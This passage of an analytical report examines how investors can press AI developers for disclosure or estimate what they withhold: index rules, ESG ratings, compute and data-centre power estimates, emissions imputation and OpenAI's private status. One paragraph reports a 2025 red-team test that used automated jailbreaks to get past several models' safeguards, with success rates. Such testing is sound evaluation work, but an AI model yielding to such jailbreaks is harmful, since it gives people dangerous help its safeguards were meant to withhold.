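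A waiting period also affects how much investors know about a company when index funds buy its shares. A company will normally have filed an annual report and several quarterly ones after 12 months, whereas investors may have little more than the prospectus after 15 trading days. Fast entry also weakens pricing pressure, because a developer that expects billions of dollars from index funds has less reason to satisfy a pension fund that asks about its training data.

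### Voting rights as a condition of entry

Index providers have used entry rules to influence companies before. In March 2017 the social media company Snap sold shares without voting rights to the public. That July, S&P stopped admitting companies with more than one share class to the S&P 500 and its two indexes of smaller companies. FTSE Russell began requiring public shareholders to hold more than 5 percent of a company's votes. MSCI considered giving companies with unequal voting rights a smaller weight, but left its main indexes unchanged and created a separate index.

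S&P's rule did not apply to existing members, so Alphabet and Facebook stayed in the S&P 500 and their founders kept their extra votes. New companies still listed with dual-class shares, including Lyft and Pinterest in 2019 and Airbnb in 2020. S&P dropped the rule in April 2023, and Airbnb joined the S&P 500 that September without giving up its dual-class shares.

The episode shows that a provider can impose a governance condition on a main index without a change in the law. But the companies preferred to keep control, and the provider gave way. An index that omits many large companies represents the market poorly, and the funds that pay to use it can switch to a competitor. A condition on AI disclosure would face the same problem, especially if it exempted current members, which include Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

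### AI in index rules and sustainability ratings

None of the main US indexes makes AI disclosure a condition of membership. Their criteria include size, float, trading volume and, for the S&P 500, profit. S&P already expects members of its US indexes to file regular reports with the SEC, so a disclosure requirement would have a precedent. S&P could ask AI developers to publish a training-content summary like the one the EU requires, which would add little work for a company that already has to write one.

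Questions about AI are more likely to arise in sustainability ratings, because specialised indexes use them to choose companies. MSCI grades companies from AAA to CCC on the issues it considers financially important in their industry. For many technology companies these include privacy and data security, which covers part of what investors ask about training data. The list of main changes planned for the 2026 model in MSCI (2025) does not mention AI. It includes a new way of scoring numerical indicators and less weight for controversies that have ended.

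S&P Global's Corporate Sustainability Assessment is a long questionnaire that differs by industry. FTSE Russell scores companies on 14 themes, such as climate change, labour standards and risk management, but AI is not one of them. Like MSCI, both include topics that can overlap with AI, so a developer might earn points for its privacy policy or risk oversight without disclosing anything about a particular model.

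Raters generally give a company little or no credit for undisclosed practices, although they may estimate missing numbers. This resembles the extreme scepticism in Milgrom's model, but it applies only to what the rater asks about. If no indicator covers training compute, the rater does not mark down a developer for concealing it.

The penalty is also small when a rating combines many topics. Suppose questions about training data make up 4 percent of a developer's score, and it has 70 points out of 100 after leaving them blank. Full answers could raise its score to 74. That would matter if a specialised index required 72 points, but the developer might gain the same four points more easily by improving its climate reporting. A developer already well above the threshold would have no reason to answer.

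### Technology companies that investors have excluded

The clearest cases of companies being excluded partly over disclosure come from specialised indexes. In 2019 S&P left Facebook out of its S&P 500 ESG Index, citing privacy concerns, including a lack of transparency about why the company collected and shared some user information. Facebook remained in the main S&P 500, so most index funds kept their shares.

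S&P removed Tesla from the same ESG index in 2022. Its reasons included weak scores on low-carbon strategy and business conduct, claims of racial discrimination, and Tesla's handling of an investigation into crashes linked to its Autopilot driver-assistance system. Tesla returned in 2023 after it published more environmental information. This fits the theory that companies disclose to be readmitted, but other investors were also pressing Tesla for such information.

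Investors acting on their own have mostly excluded technology companies over how customers use their products. Norges Bank excluded the surveillance software company Cognyte in 2022 because of the risk that its products contributed to serious human rights violations. In 2024 the Norwegian asset manager Storebrand sold its shares in the data analytics company Palantir over its work for Israel. Storebrand said Palantir had not answered its requests for information, and this contributed to the decision. The requests concerned human rights rather than how Palantir's AI worked.

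Removal from a main index has usually followed a legal restriction. In late 2020 S&P and FTSE Russell dropped Hikvision, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras that use AI, after the US government barred Americans from investing in companies it linked to China's military. American funds could no longer buy the shares, so they could not have tracked an index that included them.

Norges Bank Investment Management also screens companies before they join its benchmark. In 2025 it analysed 423 entrants and decided to avoid or sell 17 of them (4 percent). It uses language models to search for signs of fraud, corruption or forced labour, including in local-language news about small companies. Across all its screening, it decided to avoid or sell 58 companies that year. It groups these decisions under topics such as human rights, climate change and consumer interests, but has no category for AI.

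Norway's wealth fund held 0.05 percent of SpaceX at the end of June 2026, compared with 1.17 percent of Alphabet, according to The Business Times' *Norway wealth fund posts record US$184 billion profit in first half* (2026). The small stake may reflect how few SpaceX shares were available to the public rather than doubt about the company. The fund owns about 1.5 percent of the average listed company, and 1.5 percent of the roughly 5 percent of SpaceX that was publicly available would be 0.075 percent of the whole company.

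### Norway suspends its ethical exclusions

Norway's parliament suspended the ethical exclusions of the country's sovereign wealth fund in November 2025. It feared that the fund's ethics council might recommend excluding Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft because of their services to the Israeli government, according to GlobalCapital's *Norway faces up to the price of principles*. The US government had already objected when the fund sold its Caterpillar shares because the company's bulldozers were used in Gaza and the West Bank.

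The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, told parliament that the world's seven most valuable companies made up 16 percent of the fund's shares. He argued that the fund would no longer be a broad global index fund if it had to sell them, as HotNews.ro's *Mutare șoc a Norvegiei, care suspendă regulile de investiții etice* reported. *Etisk forvaltning av oljefondet*, a report for the Norwegian trade union confederation LO, acknowledges the difficulty but argues that international human rights guidelines do not allow investors to exempt whole categories of companies.

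Stoltenberg's argument implies that a company can become too large to exclude. Excluding a company that large would have a noticeable effect under Berk and van Binsbergen's formula, but it would also be expensive for the investor, as the largest AI developers know.

Under interim rules, the Council on Ethics still investigates companies and passes information to the fund's managers, but it no longer recommends exclusion, according to its annual report (2026). In October 2026 a government commission proposed permanently removing the council's power to recommend exclusion. The council's chair, Svein Richard Brandtzæg, said he would resign if the government adopted the proposals, according to ABC Color's *El líder del Consejo Ético que controla al fondo petrolero noruego amenaza* (2026). The government plans to respond in a white paper in spring 2027.

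The public could also lose a source of information. When the fund sold a company for ethical reasons, the council published its full recommendation, which could draw on years of investigation. MyJoyOnline's *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny* reported that civil society groups had told Reuters they feared this practice would end. Other investors might have learned more from a council inquiry into how armed forces use a developer's AI than from the developer's own filings, whether or not its share price fell.

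## Estimating what companies do not report

An investor who cannot get a figure from a developer by asking, voting or selling shares can try to estimate it from other evidence. The result is an imputed value, which an analyst or data vendor enters where a company has reported nothing. Large data centres are hard to hide, so outsiders can often estimate a developer's computing power and electricity use to within a factor of two or three. They have much less evidence about where training data came from or how a model did in safety tests.

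### Two ways to calculate training compute

The first method starts from the hardware:

Training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed used for training calculations. It is well below 100 percent because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days (7.776 million seconds) on 100,000 NVIDIA H100 chips. NVIDIA gives the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP) a second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 percent utilisation, the training run uses 100,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 7.776 million, or about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

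Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing behind AI models, puts typical utilisation for large training runs at 30 to 50 percent in *Estimation*. The table shows how much the estimate changes across that range.

| Utilisation | Training compute |
|---|---|
| 30 percent | 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 40 percent | 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 50 percent | 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP |

This is precise enough for some purposes, such as judging whether California's SB 53 applies. The law applies above 10^26 FLOP, and this developer would exceed that threshold unless utilisation fell below 13 percent.

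A wrong guess about numerical precision would change the estimate more. The H100 is twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, and Epoch AI believes most leading developers now use 8-bit for training. At the same utilisation, using the 8-bit speed would double the estimate to 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Nvidia's data sheets also tend to list a speed twice as high again, which applies only to a special type of calculation that skips zeros, so an analyst who made both mistakes could be out by a factor of four.

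The second method starts from the model:

Training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or parts of words it trains on. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Epoch AI prefers this method when it has the necessary information, because it avoids having to guess utilisation. But many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. If a model has 1 trillion parameters and uses 50 billion for each token, an analyst who knows only the total will overestimate its training compute by a factor of 20.

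### Testing both methods on Llama 3.1 405B

Meta published enough about its 2024 model Llama 3.1 405B to test both methods. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The second method gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, gives the same figure. Meta may have used the same formula, so the match is only limited evidence that the method is accurate.

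For the first method, Microsoft Azure's catalogue page *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, which reproduces Meta's description of the models, gives the training time as 30.84 million H100 hours. Meta reported utilisation of 38 to 43 percent. At 40 percent utilisation, the hardware method gives 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 16 percent more than the published figure.

Two adjustments can close most of the gap. One is for interruptions, during which chips do no useful work. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in one 54-day period and achieved useful training for a little over 90 percent of that time. If the 30.84 million hours include the lost time, the hardware estimate should be up to a tenth lower.

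The shortcut of six operations per parameter per token is also slightly too low. It leaves out most of the work of comparing each token with the ones before it, which grows with the length of the text. NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10^16 operations for each training sequence. At 8,192 tokens per sequence, the length Meta used for most of the training, that is about 6.5 operations per parameter per token.

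| Calculation | Training compute |
|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens, using the shortcut | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Parameters and tokens, using Nvidia's count | 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Chip hours at 40 percent utilisation | 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Chip hours at 40 percent, less a tenth for interruptions | 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP |

After both adjustments, the two methods differ by less than 5 percent. Analysts usually can't do this well, because developers rarely publish the inputs for their leading models.

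### Training compute for current models

When a developer publishes almost nothing about how it built a model, Epoch AI can estimate training compute from the model's test scores. It takes models whose compute is known, plots their scores on each test against their compute, and fits a curve. It then finds the amount of compute at which the curve matches the new model's score.

Suppose models trained with 10^25 FLOP score 60 on a test and those trained with 10^26 FLOP score 75. A model whose compute is undisclosed scores 70, two-thirds of the way between them. If each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, the estimate for that model is about 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. But a developer with better training methods or data gets a higher score from the same compute, so this method would overestimate how much it used. Epoch AI tries to limit the error by combining many tests and comparing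 models of similar efficiency.

Epoch AI grades its estimates by how far the true value might be from the recorded one. The last column applies each grade to an estimate of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Grade | 90 percent range | Lowest and highest values |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | 1.0 × 10^26 to 9.3 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | 3.1 × 10^25 to 3.1 × 10^27 FLOP |
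| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | 1.0 × 10^25 to 9.6 × 10^27 FLOP |

Epoch AI can still label an estimate "confident" if it guessed only the utilisation. It usually labels an estimate "speculative" if it had to guess both the hardware and the training time, as it did for OpenAI's GPT-4 from second-hand reports. The top of a speculative range is nearly 1,000 times the bottom, so an investor could not use such an estimate to predict what the next model will cost.

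For 2026, investors can get better information about developers than about individual models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) announced estimates of the total computing capacity that five leading developers use for research, training and serving customers. Each estimate has a 90 percent range, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The estimate for OpenAI draws on the company's statements that it used 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 0.6 gigawatts a year later. Total capacity limits how much computing any one model could have used, but the developer may have devoted most of it to other work.

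### Power capacity from satellite images

A data centre's cooling equipment has to remove nearly all the heat that its computers produce, and much of that equipment stands outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database explains how to turn a satellite image into an estimate of power. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and estimate each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of similar products. Then:

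IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the electricity available to the computers and network equipment. The cooling overhead allows for heat from sources other than this equipment, such as lighting and power supplies. To estimate the power of the whole site, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by 1.2 for large cloud companies and 1.4 for others, unless it has better information.

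Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, at one building of Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. It used a model to estimate their combined capacity at 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* put the IT power of the whole site at 237 megawatts in September 2026.

Epoch AI expects the true value to be within a factor of 1.4 of its estimate about 80 percent of the time. For Omaha, that means a range of 169 to 332 megawatts. Product specifications suggest that an estimate of cooling capacity could be wrong by a factor of two, though Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. Epoch AI adjusted the model to fit the same sites it used to check it, so the model may be less accurate at new sites.

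Air quality permits provide a second estimate. Developers usually need one for their backup diesel generators, and the application gives the generators' number and size. Their total capacity often matches the site's peak demand, but some of the largest AI data centres have less backup capacity. Epoch AI found six sources for the power capacity of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

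The method can fail badly if analysts misidentify the equipment. Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin and first calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings are also a problem because they have no obvious fans outside.

Investors can estimate how many chips a site can run from its power capacity, though this adds more error. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and by 1.14 for other IT equipment. A site with 100 megawatts of IT power could therefore run about 69,000 H100s. If the site has 1.4 times as much power as the analyst thought, it could run about 96,000. Epoch AI often infers which chips a site uses from what its owner bought in the previous quarter. It may also have to guess who uses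 the chips. For example, its entry for Omaha marks Google DeepMind as a "speculative" user.

These are also estimates of capacity, and a data centre does not always draw as much power as it could. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025) quotes a grid planner who did not know how much electricity a site rated at 100 megawatts would use. An investor worried about power shortages would want to know both a site's capacity and its actual use.

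Epoch AI estimates that on 3 December 2026 its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives a figure of 44 percent for September, across 86 sites. The database may miss many data centres below 100 megawatts, whose combined capacity could be large. Some investors can buy more detail. The research firm SemiAnalysis also uses satellite images but sells its model to companies instead of publishing it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

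### Electricity use from chip production

Another approach is to count the chips leaving the factory instead of looking at buildings. It works best at a stage of production that AI chips dominate. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 12 percent of the world's advanced chip production, but over 90 percent of the capacity for the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its memory.

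De Vries-Gao (2025), in *Artificial intelligence*, started from analysts' estimates of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's capacity for this packaging. An analyst can estimate total power demand by multiplying that capacity by the rough number of chips per packaged wafer and the power each chip draws. FlowingData's *AI energy usage rough estimates for the hardware* (2025) quotes the resulting estimate that AI hardware needing 5.3 to 9.4 gigawatts would use 46 to 82 terawatt-hours over 2025, about as much as a country such as Switzerland or Finland. This excludes chips produced during 2025. With those included, de Vries-Gao calculated that demand could reach 23 gigawatts by the end of the year.

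Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip the major manufacturers had sold as of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts. It adds up the chips' rated power and multiplies by 2.5 to cover servers, networks, cooling and other infrastructure, so the chips alone account for about 12 gigawatts. With a multiplier of 2, the total would be 24 gigawatts, very close to de Vries-Gao's figure. The multiplier may also explain why The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported "over 10 gigawatts" in January 2026 from Epoch AI's chip data.

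The number of chips is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales estimates Nvidia's from the company's revenue and chip prices. Less information is available for Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales Documentation* starts from an estimated 1.3 million second-generation Trainium chips at two data centres that Amazon built for Anthropic, and assumes that these are perhaps half of the total, which implies 2.6 million chips. If they were 40 percent, the total would be 3.25 million.

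Even a good estimate of the world total would not show an investor how much electricity one listed company uses. For that, analysts need some information from the company itself or a way to estimate what it does not report.

### How data vendors impute emissions

Investors who report the emissions of their portfolios need a figure for every company, including those that publish none. Data vendors usually fill the gaps in one of three ways:

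- **Sector average:** they multiply the company's revenue by the typical emissions per dollar of revenue in its industry.
- **Regression:** they fit an equation to companies that do report, using facts such as revenue, assets, staff numbers and location, and then apply it to the company that does not.
- **Past reports:** they take the company's last published figure and adjust it for growth.

All three methods can give wrong estimates for AI developers. If the sector average is 40 tonnes of emissions per $1 million of revenue, a developer with $5 billion of revenue gets an imputed value of 200,000 tonnes. If it triples its computing before its sales grow, the value stays the same. Anthropic's computing costs exceeded its revenue in 2025, so revenue would have been a poor guide to its emissions. A regression has the same problem if few of the companies in its data train large models. An old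 report may predate a company's largest data centres.

The Partnership for Carbon Accounting Financials (PCAF), an industry body whose standard many banks and investors follow, grades the quality of such data from 1 (best) to 5. For shares and bonds of listed companies, the grades are roughly as follows.

| PCAF score | Source of the emissions figure |
|---|---|
| 1 | The company's report, which an outsider has verified |
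| 2 | An unverified company report, or a calculation from the company's energy use |
| 3 | A calculation from how much the company produces |
| 4 | The company's revenue and a sector average |
| 5 | The size of the investment and a sector average |

An investor can average the scores across its portfolio, weighted by the amount invested. A fund with half its money in companies that score 2 and half in companies that score 4 would score 3. The score describes where a number came from rather than how accurate it is.

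Meta's figures show how much two reasonable estimation methods can differ. In 2024 the company reported using 18.4 terawatt-hours of electricity, and 5.97 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions from generating it. *The carbon and water footprints of data centers* (de Vries-Gao, 2025) lists these figures alongside those of seven other technology companies. If Meta had published only its electricity use, investors would have had to estimate the emissions.

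An analyst could apply the other seven companies' average of 363 grams per kilowatt-hour and get 6.69 million tonnes. Another could apply the worldwide data centre average of about 396 grams, which de Vries-Gao derives from International Energy Agency (IEA) figures, and get 7.29 million tonnes. The first estimate is 12 percent too high and the second is 22 percent too high, though both would normally receive a PCAF score of 2.

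Amazon presents the same problem in reverse. It reported 17.76 million tonnes of emissions from purchased electricity in 2024 but not how much electricity it used. If its electricity was as carbon-intensive as that of the eight companies, including Meta, it used about 50 terawatt-hours. The worldwide average for data centres gives about 45, and the difference is larger than Apple's entire electricity use. The American companies in the group ranged from 320 to 350 grams per kilowatt-hour, which would put Amazon at 51 to 56 terawatt-hours. The estimate therefore depends at least as much on the choice of comparison group as on the arithmetic, and nobody outside Amazon can check it unless the company publishes its electricity use.

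Vendors also have to interpret the figures that companies do report. MSCI's *The Promise and Limitations of AI in Climate Data* (2026) examined nearly 98,000 annual disclosures from about 11,000 listed companies. In about 36 percent of disclosures of direct emissions and emissions from purchased energy, companies did not specify whether the figures covered the whole business.

For purchased energy, 47 percent did not specify the accounting method. A location-based figure reflects emissions from the local electricity grid, while a market-based figure gives credit for clean energy that the company has paid for. According to Meta's figures on an NVIDIA catalogue page, training Llama 3.1 405B produced 8,930 tonnes of emissions by the location-based method and zero by the market-based method. A vendor that mixed up the two methods could record either figure for the same training run.

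### Three treatments of silence

A vendor's estimate for a company that does not report its emissions affects whether the company has a reason to report them. Suppose five AI developers emit 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 million tonnes a year, and each wants the lowest figure it can get in the vendor's database.

A vendor that wants to be neutral might enter the true average, 3 million tonnes, for any developer that does not report. The developers that emit 1 and 2 million tonnes then gain by reporting, those that emit 4 and 5 million gain by not reporting, and the one that emits 3 million has no incentive either way.

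In practice, the vendor can only calculate an average from the companies that report. Once the two cleanest developers report, the average is 1.5 million tonnes. The developer that emits 2 million would look better if it stopped reporting. The average would then fall to 1 million, and no developer would gain by reporting. The database would show total emissions of 5 million tonnes instead of the actual 15 million. This is the opposite of the unravelling that occurs when investors correctly infer the average of the silent companies. Vendors can reduce the problem by adjusting for the possibility that companies with low emissions are more likely to report.

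If the vendor instead enters a deliberately high estimate of 5 million tonnes, every developer except the worst gains by reporting. But the database will be wrong until they do. If none of the five reported, it would show a total of 25 million tonnes, which would mislead an investor adding up the emissions of a portfolio. A vendor could avoid this by keeping two figures, a neutral one for totals and a high one for comparing companies. A developer might also publish a carefully chosen partial figure to avoid the high estimate, so the vendor would need rules about what counts as reporting.

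Scoring missing data as zero suits questions about what a company does, such as whether it tests its models before release, but makes no sense for emissions, where zero is the best possible result. It gives a developer with good but unpublished tests a reason to disclose them, but gives none to a developer whose results would score zero anyway. A company that tests carefully and publishes nothing also gets the same score as one that does no testing, which makes the rating less informative about safety. If a short policy earns as many points as a full set of results, companies will publish the policy instead.

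Rating providers mix these treatments. Pfaff and Utermarck (2026), in *The evolving landscape of ESG ratings and data products*, compare seven providers of environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings:

- ISS gives the lowest grade, D-, to indicators without enough information, though it allows estimates for a small part of an assessment.
- MSCI assumes that a policy does not exist if the company has not disclosed one.
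- Morningstar Sustainalytics uses the average of similar companies but penalises those that disclose too little, in order to encourage transparency.
- S&P Global uses statistical models to fill gaps and awards more points for fuller public disclosure.
- Bloomberg limits the range of scores a company can get on an issue according to how much of the data it has disclosed.

The asset owners and managers in Pfaff and Utermarck's survey used an average of six providers each. When a developer does not disclose something, one provider may therefore deduct points while another deducts almost none, which weakens the effect of any single penalty. Sustainalytics and ISS also make adjustments for smaller companies, which may lack the staff to answer every question, but that reason does not apply to the largest AI developers.

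There is little direct evidence on which treatment persuades AI developers to disclose more. Air pollution rules provide some support for deliberately high estimates. Under the US Acid Rain Program, power plants must measure their sulphur dioxide continuously. When a monitor fails, the plant has to enter a substitute value, which is higher if the monitor has been unreliable, up to the most the plant could emit. Plants need an allowance for every ton, so gaps in the data can cost them money, and their monitors usually work more than 95 percent of the time. But the plants are legally required to measure, while an AI developer that gets a poor estimate from a data vendor has broken no rule and owes nothing.

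Tesla's return to an S&P sustainability index is weak evidence that low scores encourage technology companies to disclose more. Neutral estimates seem to have less effect. Outsiders can already estimate Amazon's electricity use to within about 20 percent, but the company still gave no figure in its 2025 report.

### Why training data and safety results resist estimation

Analysts can estimate unreported emissions because electricity, chips and carbon dioxide have a stable physical relationship, but they can't work out which books are in a dataset from its size. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that Meta's training data was roughly 50 percent general knowledge, 25 percent mathematics and reasoning, 17 percent computer code and 8 percent text in other languages. It also explains how Meta removed duplicates and filtered out low-quality pages. But it doesn't name the sources, so a pension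 fund can't use it to identify who might sue.

Averages do not help much either. If three of five developers had used pirated books, an investor might put the chance that a sixth had done so at 60 percent. That would be a reasonable starting point for pricing the sixth developer's shares. But its legal bill could be zero or several billion dollars, depending on whether it used the books, and an estimate halfway between would be wrong in either case.

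Safety results are specific to each model. A larger model trained on more data will probably be more capable, so an analyst can roughly estimate some dangerous abilities from training compute or public test scores. But those figures are little help in judging whether the developer's safeguards work, because two developers could build equally capable models, one of which refuses to help make a weapon while the other complies. Serious failures are also rare, so a good record over the past year may be weak evidence about the next one.

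When a company does not disclose its training data, outsiders can sometimes identify part of it by giving the model the start of a passage and checking whether it reproduces the rest. In 2025, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B, a smaller relative of the model above, had memorised 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce 50-token excerpts at least half the time. This is strong evidence that the text was in the training data. They found little memorisation of most other books they tested, but a model can train on a book without memorising it, so the method cannot show that a work was not used. It also works best when the developer has released the model, as Meta did, because researchers can then measure the probability of each word.

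Lawsuits can reveal more because a court can make a developer hand over its records. In early 2025, documents from a case brought by authors showed that Meta had used LibGen, a pirate library, to train Llama models. Meta's technical report had been public for about six months and had not named any such source. Meta won the main part of the case in June 2025, so the documents did not lead to a large payment to those authors.

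Anthropic's settlement the same year covered roughly 480,000 works at about $3,000 each, which gave investors a rate for estimating other developers' liability. If another developer had downloaded 200,000 eligible works from pirate libraries, the same rate would imply a settlement of about $600 million. The rate may not apply elsewhere, because it depended on how Anthropic had obtained the books and on which authors had registered their copyright. Litigation is also slow, and much of the evidence stays confidential. The developer may have replaced the model several times by the time any documents become public.

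Anyone with access to a model can test its safety by seeing how it responds to dangerous requests. In January 2025 the technology company Cisco put the same 50 harmful prompts to several models, using an automated method to get around their safeguards. The attacks succeeded every time against DeepSeek's R1, 64 percent of the time against Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and 26 percent of the time against OpenAI's o1-preview. Those models are now out of date, but the test compared them on one scale, which developers' own reports rarely do. With only 50 prompts, the true rate for Gemini could plausibly have been from about 51 to 77 percent.

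Tests like this cover only what the public can use, so outsiders cannot examine unreleased models or find out what the developer knew before a release. Government institutes and specialist evaluators can sometimes test models earlier and with fewer safeguards in place, but they need the developer's cooperation and may have to agree with it on what they publish.

Incident databases record harm after it has happened, mostly from news reports. They help investors find events that companies leave out of their filings, such as most of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues studied, but they are less useful for ranking developers. If one chatbot has 30 recorded incidents and another has 10, the first may be more dangerous, or it may have three times as many users. To calculate a rate, an investor would need to know how often people use each system, which developers seldom publish in a comparable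 form. Journalists are also more likely to cover a striking harm, such as a chatbot insulting a student, than a safeguard that fails unnoticed, so the databases may omit such failures.

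## Why private AI developers are largely out of reach

An analyst can count the cooling towers at an OpenAI data centre whether or not OpenAI is listed. Pricing, voting and exclusion are harder to use against a private company. The argument that they don't work at all has four premises:

1. Investors can mark a company down only if its securities trade.
2. Shareholders can vote for disclosure only if outsiders can buy shares that carry votes.
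3. Exclusion hurts a company only if it has a place in an index or a portfolio to lose.
4. A company has to file public reports only once it has registered its shares with the SEC.

### OpenAI's position in December 2026

OpenAI came close to leaving this category in 2026. On 8 June, its *Confidential submission of draft S-1 to the SEC* (2026) announced that the company had filed for a listing. In a confidential filing, SEC staff read and comment on a draft prospectus that the public can't see. The company doesn't have to publish the draft until 15 days before it starts marketing the shares, so the pension fund learned nothing about OpenAI's models from the filing. OpenAI added that some things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company".

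Within three weeks, OpenAI's listing had begun to slip. Financial Express' *OpenAI to delay IPO until 2027* (2026) relays a New York Times report that bankers had offered OpenAI a choice between waiting until 2027 for a $1 trillion valuation and listing sooner at a lower valuation. Altman called the lower valuation a "nonstarter".

In September Altman gave a different reason for the delay, telling Fortune in an interview that OpenAI had work to do on safety and alignment, according to Ma (2026) in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering*, he told staff that AI that improves itself might change the world in surprising ways, and that OpenAI might have good reasons to be private while that happened. These explanations don't contradict each other, so outsiders can't tell how much safety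 had to do with the delay. Exame reported that by 1 December OpenAI was aiming to go public in the first half of 2027.

### The premises tested on OpenAI

The premise about pricing is the weakest. In September OpenAI wanted to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Some investors then cut their commitments during a sell-off in AI shares, according to *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back* (Dina, 2026). By December OpenAI was seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had extended the deadline for joining the round.

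If both valuations include the new money, $20 billion buys 1.6 percent of OpenAI at the lower valuation and 1.43 percent at the higher one. The difference, 0.17 percent of the company, is worth about $2 billion. That is significant pricing pressure, and it affects OpenAI more than it would Alphabet because OpenAI loses billions of dollars a month and has to keep raising money.

Only the investors whom OpenAI invites into a funding round can put pressure on it by refusing its price, and their reported complaints were about money. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (2026) mentions doubts about OpenAI's annualised figures and its non-binding spending commitments, which are partly a question about compute. A pension fund outside the round cannot apply this pressure because it has not been offered a price. OpenAI's shares also don't trade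 daily, so researchers can't measure how investors react when it withholds information.

Shareholder votes give investors almost no way to obtain data from private AI developers. Rule 14a-8 covers only companies subject to the SEC's proxy rules, so even an investor with a billion dollars of OpenAI shares can't use it to put a request on a ballot. Votes against directors would not help either, because under OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation its non-profit foundation appoints the board of the business.

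OpenAI has no index membership to lose, but investors can still exclude it by refusing to buy the new shares it often issues. A large fund that declined to join the current funding round would withhold money OpenAI wants. Many other investors would have to decline too for this to have much effect, since SoftBank, Sequoia Capital, Andreessen Horowitz and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX are among those expected to take part.

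### How a company can grow this large in private

The last premise, that mandatory reports need registration, is correct under US law. A company must register any sale of shares unless an exemption applies, and the most widely used exemptions are in SEC rules called Regulation D. They let a company sell an unlimited amount of securities to "accredited" investors, as the Center for American Progress explains. Under Rule 506(b), the company may not advertise the offer but may include up to 35 buyers who are not accredited. Rule 506(c) allows advertising, but the company must verify that every buyer is accredited.

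Institutions with enough assets qualify as accredited investors. So do individuals with an income above $200,000 ($300,000 for a couple) or a net worth above $1 million, according to Legal 500's *SEC Proposes Rule Changes And Seeks Comments On Additional Accredited Investor Pathways* (2026).

A separate rule, section 12(g) of the Securities Exchange Act, is meant to catch private companies that have become widely owned. SEC's *Changes to Exchange Act Registration Requirements* sets out the current test. A company must register a class of shares within 120 days of the end of its financial year if, on the last day of that year, it had more than $10 million in assets and either of these held the class:

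- 2,000 or more holders in total
- 500 or more holders who are not accredited investors

The company would then have to file annual and quarterly reports even if it never sold a share to the public. Congress created the test in 1964. The limit used to be 500 holders of any kind, which helped push Google to list in 2004 and Facebook in 2012. Congress raised it to 2,000 about a month before Facebook's shares began trading.

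Three features of the count make it easy to stay below the limit. Holders who received their shares under an employee compensation plan don't count. Nichols, of the law firm Cooley, points out that each class of shares has its own limit. And the test counts "holders of record", the names in the company's register. Under eCFR's *Definition of securities “held of record”*, the government's online text of the rule, a corporation, partnership or trust normally counts as one holder, however many people have money in it.

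Suppose a developer has one class of shares, and its register lists 1,200 accredited investors, 450 others and 5,000 employees with shares from the company's plan. The employees don't count, so the total is 1,650, of whom 450 are not accredited, and the developer passes both tests. If a bank pools the money of 10,000 wealthy clients in one fund and buys shares, the total rises by one. If employees sell some of their shares to 60 people who are not accredited, those buyers count, so the number of non-accredited holders rises to 510 and the developer has to register. A developer can avoid this by arranging for employees to sell to a few large institutions, which is how OpenAI's staff sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025.

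As a safeguard, the rule counts the underlying owners individually if a company knows, or has reason to know, that investors are using a form of ownership mainly to get around the limit. That purpose is difficult to prove because pooled funds also save on fees and paperwork.

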